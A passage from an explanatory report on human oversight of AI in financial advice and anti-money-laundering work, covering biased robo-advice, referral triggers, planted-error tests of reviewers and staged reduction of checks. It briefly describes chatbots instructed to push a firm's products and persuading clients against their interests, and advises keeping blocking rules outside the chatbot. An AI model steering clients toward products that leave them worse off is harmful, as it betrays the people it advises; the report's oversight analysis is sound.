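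The advice also depended on how people asked. Requests written by men, by people with more financial knowledge and by people who had already used AI for financial guidance led to about 5% more wealth at 60. According to MIT Sloan, differences in investment advice alone left women and less financially literate users with about $50,000 less. About two-thirds of the gender gap in recommended holdings of diversified share funds came from differences in what men and women wrote. The rest arose because the model recommended more shares when the researchers labelled the same request as coming from a man.

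A firm can reduce the part that comes from people's requests by asking every client the same questions. In the simulation, a structured request with more financial details led to steadier spending. But a questionnaire doesn't help if the model uses few of the answers.

In *One Size Fits None*, GPT-4o and three versions of GPT-5.4 advised 1,000 invented clients, choosing from 20 products. For most models, the client's stated risk tolerance accounted for 57% to 88% of the weight in a statistical model that predicted the recommendations. The largest version, GPT-5.4, used the client's facts more evenly. Web search made portfolios more diversified, but it also led the three GPT-5.4 versions to give different clients more similar portfolios.

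Relying on one answer is risky because people do not answer consistently. *Same Person, Different Advice* used a US survey in which 41% of people gave a different answer about risk two years later. The researchers gave seven models the financial details of 800 of the households surveyed, once with each answer. The models were OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, Mistral Large 4, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

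When the answer changed, the recommended share of stocks moved by 24 to 35 percentage points on average, depending on the model. Repeating the question with the same answer moved it by only 0.6 to 4.2 points. The researchers do not claim that human advisers would do better, since any adviser who relied heavily on one answer would have the same problem. They also did not measure whether clients lost money.

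One remedy is to discount the answer. The researchers use a standard formula from the theory of testing:

estimated attitude = expected answer + λ × (actual answer − expected answer)

λ = (r − R²) / (1 − R²)

The expected answer is the one the client's age, income and wealth predict. Here r is the correlation between people's answers on the two occasions, and R² is the share of the variation in answers that age, income and wealth explain. In the survey, r was 0.47 and R² was 0.21, so λ is 0.33. If the predicted answer is level 2 on the four-level scale and the client chooses level 3, the adviser should treat the client as being at level 2.33. GPT-6 Luna recommended about 28 points more in stocks for each level, so the discount would reduce the effect of that one-level difference to about 9 points.

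With the discount, a client who really has become bolder gets only a third of the change they asked for. Asking the client a clarifying question avoids this. In a scripted test, one question cut the average change from 33.5 points to 1.9 when the client corrected their answer, and left the change in place when the client confirmed it. But real clients may confirm an answer they misunderstood.

### Limiting products and blocking unsuitable recommendations

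A firm that cannot rely on its clients can start by limiting what the software may recommend, instead of sending every recommendation to an adviser. These limits reduce the loss from each error. If shares fall by 30% and other assets keep their value, a client with €50,000 loses €15,000 in a portfolio of 100% shares and €9,000 in one with 60% shares.

The limit also affects clients for whom 100% shares would be suitable, such as a 30-year-old with a secure income who is saving for retirement. At the French robo-adviser, about 72% of recommendations had a score of 7, 8 or 9, which meant 60% to 80% shares, so a 60% limit would have affected many clients. Excluding products that are hard to sell or can lose more than the client invested harms clients less, because few people need them.

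Automatic rules can block a recommendation that conflicts with the client's answers. For example, a firm might forbid the software to invest money in shares if the client needs it within three years. Greubel and colleagues propose a rule against recommending a product if another available one offers the same benefits and never pays less. To check this for the two funds in their experiment, a program would only have to apply the fee formula to the client's amount. The firm could make an exception if it recorded a reason specific to the client.

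The rule should run outside the chatbot, so that instructions to promote a product cannot switch it off. It should also block the recommendation instead of showing a warning, because telling clients that the bank might benefit did not weaken the chatbot's influence.

EU rules already forbid firms to pay staff for recommending one investment when another would suit the client better. Greubel and colleagues want regulators to make clear that a similar restriction applies to programming an AI system to favour a product. It would be odd to forbid a firm to pay an adviser to push a fund but let it instruct a chatbot to do so.

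Product limits and automatic rules cannot detect a fact the client left out. Marta, the pharmacist in the earlier example, did not mention the €90,000 she would need for her brother's half of the house, so a rule about money needed within three years would have allowed the recommendation she received.

### When to refer a client to a person

A firm can send a recommendation to an adviser when the client's answers or choices suggest a problem. The triggers below follow from the evidence in this section and the earlier examples, but no experiment has tested them together.

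| Trigger | Reason | What the adviser asks |
|---|---|---|
| The client chooses a portfolio at least two levels riskier than recommended | Clients raised the risk far more often than they lowered it | Why they want more risk, and what a large loss would mean for them |
| Two answers about risk still conflict after a clarifying question | One answer can move the advice by over 20 points | Which answer they meant, with an example in euros |
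| The decision is hard to reverse, such as giving up a guaranteed pension | Nobody can repair the error later | What income they need, and who depends on it |
| The client is investing most of their savings | An error could leave them without money for emergencies | What else they may have to pay for |
| The client asks for a person or says the advice does not fit | They may know something the form left out | What the form missed |

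Triggers save money only if they pick out clients whose recommendations are often wrong. Suppose software makes 10,000 recommendations a year and 500 are wrong. The triggers refer 1,500 clients, 300 of whom have wrong recommendations, so the chance of error is 20% among referred clients and 2.4% among the rest. The losses, costs and reviewer are the same as in the earlier advice example, where a check broke even at a 7.2% chance of error.

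Reviewing the 1,500 referred clients gains about €200,000, while reviewing all 10,000 would lose about €230,000. The triggers have to catch more than about 108 of the 500 errors to be worth using. Reviewing 1,500 clients picked at random would catch only 75 on average.

Even with these triggers, 374 clients receive wrong recommendations. The triggers miss 200 of these clients, and the adviser corrects 150 of the 300 flagged errors but introduces 24 new ones. The firm can reduce the total by improving the questionnaire, which costs little per client once the new questions are in place.

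A trigger can also overwhelm the staff. If the French robo-adviser had called every client who chose more risk than it recommended, it would have made about 16 calls a day. At half an hour each, that is eight hours of calls, seven days a week. Calling only after changes of two levels or more would reduce the number of calls and still include clients who move from 70% to 100% shares.

### Checking a sample afterwards

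A firm can find what its rules and triggers miss by reviewing a sample of completed recommendations. The reviewer should speak to some of the clients, because a recommendation can look suitable when the file leaves out something like Marta's house. If these conversations often reveal large expenses that the form missed, the firm can add a question about them to every client's form.

Suppose the firm makes 833 recommendations a month, a fifth of them to clients over 60, and an error makes the software recommend too much risk to all of those clients. About 167 people receive bad advice before the first monthly sample. A sample of 50 files should include about ten of them, enough for a reviewer who compares the clients by age to notice a pattern. The firm then has to contact everyone affected, so it needs to keep each client's answers, the recommendation and the alternatives that the software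 considered.

### Who gets to speak to a person

Firms sometimes offer a human adviser only to clients with enough money. This can make commercial sense because larger accounts bring in higher fees and lose more money from the same percentage error. But losing €3,000 may harm someone with €5,000 in savings more than losing €30,000 harms someone with €500,000.

Jonaityte (2026), in *Institutional Legitimacy as a Heuristic for Following Digital Financial Advice*, designed an experiment on how people judge rules for access to human support. In February 2026, 403 online participants from EU countries saw a recommendation and divided money between cash, bonds and shares. Jonaityte varied whether the recommendation appeared to come from a bank or an independent provider, and whether it included a disclaimer. Participants then read a rule that either gave everyone equal access to human support or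 made access depend on wealth, and rated its fairness, legitimacy and inclusiveness.

According to the draft, its published results are simulated placeholders for testing, so its figures aren't evidence. Even the final results would be of limited use, because participants read about access to a person but never spoke to one. They had also finished the investment task before they read the rule, so the experiment cannot show whether human help improves people's choices. The Canadian trial described earlier, which compares planners with AI alone, comes closer to answering that question.

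### People who would otherwise get no advice

The strongest argument for giving algorithmic advice without an adviser is that many people would not pay for a human one. Blumberg (2026) reports that over half of Americans in a 2025 survey had asked AI for financial advice, while about 40% had worked with a human adviser. Choukhmane and colleagues note that human advice is often expensive and can be poor or biased by commissions.

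Suppose a suitable recommendation leaves a client €1,000 better off than no advice and a wrong one €1,000 worse off, which keeps the €2,000 difference from the earlier example. If 5% of recommendations are wrong, clients gain €900 on average. A perfect check of every recommendation would raise the average gain to €1,000, but if its price drove away more than one client in ten, clients as a group would be worse off than without the check.

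If 40% of recommendations were wrong, the average gain without checks would be only €200. The same check would then be worthwhile even if it drove away three-quarters of the clients. A firm that defends unchecked advice as cheap therefore also has to estimate how often the advice is wrong.

Some clients who leave a regulated service may ask a general chatbot, which may keep no record of suitability and have no rules against recommending unsuitable products. This strengthens the case for a cheap regulated service, but less so if the firm uses the service to sell its own expensive funds, because a persuasive chatbot can leave clients worse off than if they had no advice.

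Averages also don't show who bears the losses. Small gains for other clients don't help a client who loses their emergency savings, and clients with little money are the least likely to have another adviser who could spot the mistake. Firms should set the strictest limits where a loss would leave the client unable to pay for necessities, even if the sum is small.

For a diversified fund that the client can sell at any time, product limits, automatic rules and sampling are probably enough. A client facing an irreversible decision needs to talk to a person, even if the client cannot pay for the conversation. If one client in 50 faces such a decision and a conversation costs €60, the firm can cover the cost by charging every client €1.20.

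## Measuring reviewers and deciding when to change the checks

The easiest figure to collect about reviewers is the override rate, the share of outputs that they change or reject. On its own it says little, because it adds together the errors they correct and the right answers they spoil, and it depends on how often the algorithm is wrong:

override rate = e × d + (1 − e) × f

As before, e is the chance that an output is wrong, d is the correction rate and f is the spoiling rate. The table compares two hypothetical teams that each review 10,000 outputs.

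| | Careful reviewers, good model | Careless reviewers, bad model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 200 | 2,000 |
| Wrong outputs corrected | 180 (d = 90%) | 200 (d = 10%) |
| Right outputs spoiled | 120 (f = 1.2%) | 100 (f = 1.25%) |
| Override rate | 3% | 3% |
| Wrong outputs after review | 140 | 1,900 |

A target for the override rate would not help, because staff can meet it by changing right answers.

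*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026), a conceptual article on AI in software security, suggests comparing the override rate with the model's measured error rate. If a model is wrong in 20% of cases and reviewers override 3%, they cannot be correcting more than 15% of its errors. The comparison identifies the careless team but cannot prove that the other team is careful, since a 3% override rate and a 2% error rate are consistent with any value of d. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends also looking at reviewers' reasons and the time they take, and reading some of the cases.

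### Planting errors

A firm can measure d by giving reviewers outputs that it knows are wrong. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) sets out a procedure for testing AI judgement in science, which a firm could adapt as follows:

1. Two senior employees decide a case independently, without the algorithm. The firm uses the case only if they agree.
2. The firm saves the correct version as a reference.
3. It makes a copy with one error, such as a recommendation that ignores a house purchase mentioned in the client's notes.
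4. It mixes the copy into a reviewer's normal work.
5. It records whether the reviewer corrected the error, how long the review took and which records the reviewer opened.

The procedure also compares how many errors reviewers find with and without an explicit instruction to look for them. If reviewers find far more with the instruction, they have the skill but don't normally use it, so more training would probably achieve little.

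Suppose a reviewer corrects 30 of 50 planted errors. The best estimate of d is 60%, with a 95% interval from about 46% to 72%. If L and M are €2,000, f is 2% and time and delay cost €35, the break-even error chance is between 5.1% and 7.8%. The firm should check outputs that are wrong 10% of the time and leave alone those that are wrong 4% of the time. For outputs that are wrong 6.5% of the time, the test is too small to show whether checking is worthwhile. With about 370 planted errors, and the reviewer still correcting 60% of them, the break-even range would narrow to between 5.6% and 6.6%.

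If 2% of cases contain a planted error, a reviewer who handles 20 cases a day needs about six months to see 50 planted errors. A firm can get an answer sooner by pooling the whole team's results, but the average may hide one reviewer who misses nearly every error.

Measuring the spoiling rate, f, takes many more cases. If a reviewer spoils 2 of 100 right outputs, f could be anywhere from about 0.6% to 7%. Even if d were exactly 60%, the break-even would then lie between 3.8% and 13.1%. If the reviewer spoils 20 of 1,000, the break-even range narrows to between 5.0% and 7.6%. The firm can use ordinary work that a second person has confirmed was right, so it does not have to construct these 1,000 cases.

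A firm that measures only d may adopt a change that makes its reviewers worse overall. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) gives an example from AI systems that check other AI systems' work. Showing the checkers a detailed record of how the work was done cut missed errors from 1.4% to zero but raised false alarms from 39% to 60%. If half of the items are flawed, the record is worth showing only if a missed error is at least about 15 times as harmful as a false alarm.

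### What planted errors miss

People find errors more easily when errors are common. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous cells in images. When only 10% of the images showed cancerous cells, the students missed 51.1% of those images on average. Majority votes made this worse, because when each person is more likely than not to miss a case, the majority is even more likely to miss it.

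The researchers then ran a field experiment on a platform where people label medical images. A fifth of the unlabelled images showed cancerous cells. The platform mixed in images with known answers and gave people feedback on those. People missed fewer cancerous cells when half of the feedback images showed them than when a fifth did.

A special test in which half of the cases are wrong will therefore probably overstate d. Planting errors in everyday work may itself raise d by making reviewers more attentive, but then the measured rate may hold only while the planting continues. According to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, many airports similarly project stored images of weapons onto X-rays of real bags, which lets them measure screeners, give them feedback and make threats less rare.

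The planted errors may also differ from the real ones. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI reviewers. The best system caught 71. Together the systems caught 93, and the seven they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information. A firm that plants only wrong numbers would overlook this weakness, so it should also delete information, such as a payment from an alert file. Litvak does not know how closely the planted errors match those in real papers.

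Ghanem proposes measuring the mismatch by dividing reviewers' miss rate on the software's own errors by their miss rate on planted ones. Suppose reviewers miss 40% of planted errors but 60% of the software's own, perhaps because the software's errors come with plausible explanations. The ratio is then 1.5, and using the real d of 40% raises the break-even in the example from 6.0% to 8.9%. To calculate the ratio, the firm has to find some of the software's real errors another way, such as through a second review.

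The measured detection rate also depends on where planted errors enter the process. Suppose a bank plants 50 errors before an automatic filter, which passes 40 to analysts, who correct 24. The analysts' d is 60%, but the whole process catches only 48%. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes this kind of end-to-end test for companies that use AI to do AI research, and notes that nobody has published a comparable test of those companies' human reviewers.

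Planted errors cannot show how often the software is wrong. *Randomization to Reduce Terror Threats at Large Venues* (2025) describes the same limit in covert tests of security guards. If visitors bring 30 forbidden items and guards find 70%, nine get through. Searching a random tenth of the visitors again would find about one of the nine, too few to estimate the total.

### Having a second person review blind

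A second reviewer who sees neither the algorithm's output nor the first reviewer's decision can find real errors, but also makes mistakes. In *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026), three experts independently assessed the same 280 pieces of AI-assisted research. Their average agreement (kappa) was 0.67. If each expert had rejected half of the work, two of them would have disagreed on about one piece in six, on average.

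Treating the second reviewer's answers as correct can badly distort f. Suppose the first reviewer wrongly changes 2% of correct outputs, and the second reviewer is wrong on 5% of the same cases. If there are only two possible answers and the mistakes are independent, the reviewers disagree in 6.8% of cases. A firm that used 6.8% as f would calculate a break-even of 12.8% instead of 6.0%, and might drop a useful check.

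A third person, with more time and access to all the records, should therefore decide the cases on which the two reviewers disagree. Both reviewers can also make the same mistake, so the third person should read a few of the cases on which they agreed.

### When the right answer is hard to establish

Reviewers can judge a past anti-money-laundering decision from the file, without knowing whether the customer committed a crime. Under the US rules that FinCEN applied to Bank of America, a transaction can be suspicious if it has no apparent lawful purpose and the bank, after examining the available facts, knows of no reasonable explanation for it. Reviewers may still disagree about what is reasonable, and a missing record can make a bad decision look sound.

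Some mistakes come to light later, such as when police ask about a customer whose alert an analyst had closed. For each one, the bank should find out whether an analyst saw the activity and dismissed it or never received it. At Bank of America, much of the suspicious activity never reached investigators, so a test of the investigators alone would have missed the main problem. The bank's settlement requires it to review past transactions with an independent third party, according to Khaama Press. Such a review can find missed suspicious activity, but only years after it happened.

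*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that AI companies record what kind of review each output received, which defects were found later, how serious they were and how long they took to find. A bank or insurer could keep the same record, but recent months will look better because their errors have had less time to surface. The firm should compare outputs of the same age, for example by counting errors found within a year of the decision.

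Investment results are even less informative. Suppose shares earn an average of four percentage points a year more than bonds, and the yearly gap has a standard deviation of 16 points. It would take about 60 years of results to show with 95% confidence that shares do better. Adding clients wouldn't reduce the number of years needed, because they all invest in the same market.

A firm can learn more by calling some clients a year later and asking whether they needed the money sooner than planned. If they needed it because of an illness, the advice may still have been right. If they needed it for a house purchase they already expected, the firm should have found out through the adviser or the questionnaire.

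### Four stages

A firm can use these measurements to reduce its checks in stages.

| Stage | What people do | Evidence needed to move on |
|---|---|---|
| Run in parallel | Staff decide every case without seeing the software's output, which has no effect | The software's error rate for each type of case, after a third person has settled disagreements |
| Check everything | A reviewer examines every output before it takes effect | Measured d and f, and an error rate clearly below the break-even for some types of case |
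| Check by risk | Reviewers examine the types above the break-even and a random sample of the rest | Several months of samples below the limit, and a cap on the loss from any one error |
| Sample | Reviewers examine a random sample of all outputs | The firm stays here only while the samples remain below the limit |

"Clearly below" should allow for uncertainty in both the error rate and the break-even rate. In the example, the break-even rate could be as low as 5.1%. If 6 of a firm's 200 independently confirmed cases of one type were wrong, the error rate is 3% but could be as high as 6.4%, so the firm should keep checking every case. If 15 of 500 were wrong, the error rate is still 3%, but the upper limit falls to 4.9%, so the firm can stop checking every case.

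Parallel running is expensive because it saves no labour, but it lets the firm measure how often staff are wrong without the software. The firm can no longer measure this once everyone has seen the software's answers.

Overall accuracy is a poor guide to the third stage. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test of two AI systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's cases and 29.6% of the other's. A plausible reason is that the second system was better at identifying its own doubtful cases.

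The random sample of low-risk cases also finds errors that the software cannot flag. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated checks on US food-aid payments. When reviewers corrected 60% of the real errors that the software flagged, 17 jurisdictions reached the target if staff reviewed only flagged cases, and 24 did if staff also reviewed other cases in the ordinary way. With perfect reviewers, the numbers were 21 and 27. In the simulation, nobody reviewed a flagged case twice, so any error the reviewer missed remained. A firm can avoid this by including some reviewed cases in its sample.

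From July 2027, EU firms will probably have to stay at the "check everything" stage when they accept or refuse customers, because the law requires meaningful human intervention.

### When to bring checks back

The firm should decide in advance what will make it restore checks, and for which cases.

| Trigger | What the firm does |
|---|---|
| New model version | Runs the new version on stored cases, has people judge the answers that changed, then checks all live outputs until it has new error rates |
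| New product | Checks every recommendation of that product |
| New laundering method | Checks every alert that resembles it and reopens similar closed ones |
| More errors in the sample | Checks every case of the affected types |
| Reviewers catch fewer planted errors | Adds second reviews, and looks at workload and training |

A supplier may change a model without changing the product's name, so the contract should require notice of model changes. Ghanem recommends measuring again after every change of model or vendor.

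The firm needs a limit on the number of errors in the sample to distinguish a real rise from chance. Suppose it reviews 200 cases a month and normally finds six errors. If it restores full checks whenever it finds 12 or more, it will do so by chance alone about once in four years. If the true error rate doubles to 6%, the firm has a slightly better than even chance of finding 12 or more errors in any month, so it will take about two months on average to restore full checks. A lower limit would detect the rise sooner but cause more false alarms.

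A rise in corrections by reviewers is harder to interpret, because the software may have become worse or the reviewers better. If the reviewers catch the same share of planted errors as before, the software is more likely the cause. A fall in corrections is equally ambiguous and can be more dangerous, because the software may have improved or tired reviewers may be missing errors.

Returning to full checks also requires enough analysts. Suppose a bank receives 4,000 alerts a month, each needing 30 minutes, and an analyst has 140 hours a month for reviews. Checking every alert takes about 14 analysts, while sampling 300 takes about one. If the bank has kept only one analyst, returning to full checks will create a backlog of about 3,700 alerts in the first month. To prevent this, it needs trained staff it can borrow or older rules it can switch on. Moody's notes in *Managing team size to include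 AI Coworkers* that supervisors may want to see sustained results before a bank changes its staffing.

Someone whose budget doesn't benefit from fewer checks should decide whether a trigger has been met. Bank of America's own tests had found the problem that led to its penalty, but its managers kept the threshold anyway. Jones Walker's *The Good, The Bad, And The Ugly Of Banking AI* (2026) instead treats the penalty as a warning against overreliance on automated monitoring.

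### Can software earn its independence?

Moody's suggests in *Human in the loop* that firms may come to treat AI agents like new analysts, reviewing them closely before giving them autonomy. In its survey of 600 risk and compliance professionals, 42% considered human oversight mandatory and about 5% were comfortable with fully autonomous systems. The argument for this approach is that a firm with good evidence about routine cases can move its reviewers to harder ones. Ghanem hypothesizes that carefully auditing a sample may catch more errors than approving every case at high volume, but says this still needs testing.

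The comparison with a new analyst has limits. An analyst handles perhaps 20 cases a day, while software can repeat one mistake in thousands of cases before anyone notices. A new model version is also more like a new employee than the same employee with more experience. Launderers can look for whatever the software lets through, so last year's record is a weaker guide to how it will handle this year's cases.

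The most serious objection concerns rare, severe failures. Suppose a failure happens once in 10,000 cases and costs €5 million, an average of €500 per case. The chance that 3,000 cases pass without one is 74%, so the firm would probably see a clean record even though the risk is large. It would need about 30,000 clean cases to be 95% confident that the rate was below one in 10,000. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that tests before use cannot cover every failure of a flexible agent, so people need to supervise it while it works.

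Even if this objection holds, checking every output may not help. At the earlier costs, which include €75 per case for time, delay and spoiled answers, reviewers would have to catch at least 15% of these failures for the check to be worth its cost. They might not, because people miss more when errors are rare, and *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* itself says that reviewing outputs alone does not reliably catch agents' errors. A cap on the loss limits the damage even if nobody notices the failure. A bank could let software close alerts without review only if the payments total less than €5,000, and a robo-adviser could send every irreversible decision to a person. Firms can then let software handle small, reversible cases alone once it has proved reliable on them, but a clean record there would not justify removing the cap.

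### Stages in practice

Products and guidance from 2025 and 2026 mostly just require a person to check everything. *The Agentic Oversight Framework*, from the compliance software company Sardine, has banks train AI agents on their existing procedures, with a person approving every review. The Paypers' *FIS AML agent built with Anthropic reaches US banks* (2026) describes an agent that investigates alerts but cannot close a case until an analyst confirms. Amalgamated Bank, which helped design the agent, projects that it will cut the time for first-level alert reviews by more than 90% and for deeper investigations by about 98%. If the forecast holds, a ten-hour investigation would take about 12 minutes, and the bank would need to plant errors to find out whether analysts still catch mistakes in that time.

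A senior financial-crime specialist at a large bank told KPMG that regulation prevents software from making the final decision on a suspicious activity report. In the US, examiners expect a person to make that decision, but the reporting rule does not require it.

Advice on moving beyond full checks is less precise. In *How Compliance Teams Are Putting AI Agents to Work in AML/KYC*, published by a software vendor, a practitioner recommends starting with duplicate alerts and spot checks below set thresholds, with regular sampling. Starting with duplicates is sensible because wrongly removing one does little harm if the original stays open.

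The British bank Starling has gone further. The Paypers' *Starling Bank deploys AI agent for AML alerts* reports that the bank's agent investigates an alert and reaches a decision within 17 seconds. Starling has not disclosed how much people review those decisions, so outsiders cannot tell which stage it has reached. In 2024 the Financial Conduct Authority fined the bank after finding, among other failings, that it had no formal method for testing and calibrating its sanctions screening.

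The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's financial regulator, published guidelines on AI risk on 7 October 2026. According to The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools* (2026), financial institutions should have their governance, lists of AI uses and risk assessments ready by October 2027, and meet the expectations on testing, monitoring and human oversight by October 2028. These deadlines apply to firms and don't set a timetable for any particular system. But the risk assessment must consider how much autonomy the firm has given the AI, so a firm that removes a human check should assess the system again.

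Under the guidelines, a firm should also consider limiting, suspending or replacing a supplier's AI service if it cannot bring the service's risks within the limits it has set, according to The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector* (2026). Fintech News Singapore describes a separate framework for AI agents, which covers how a firm authorises an agent's actions, when a person steps in and what the firm records. MAS plans to consult the industry in 2027 on what further guidance is needed for AI agents.
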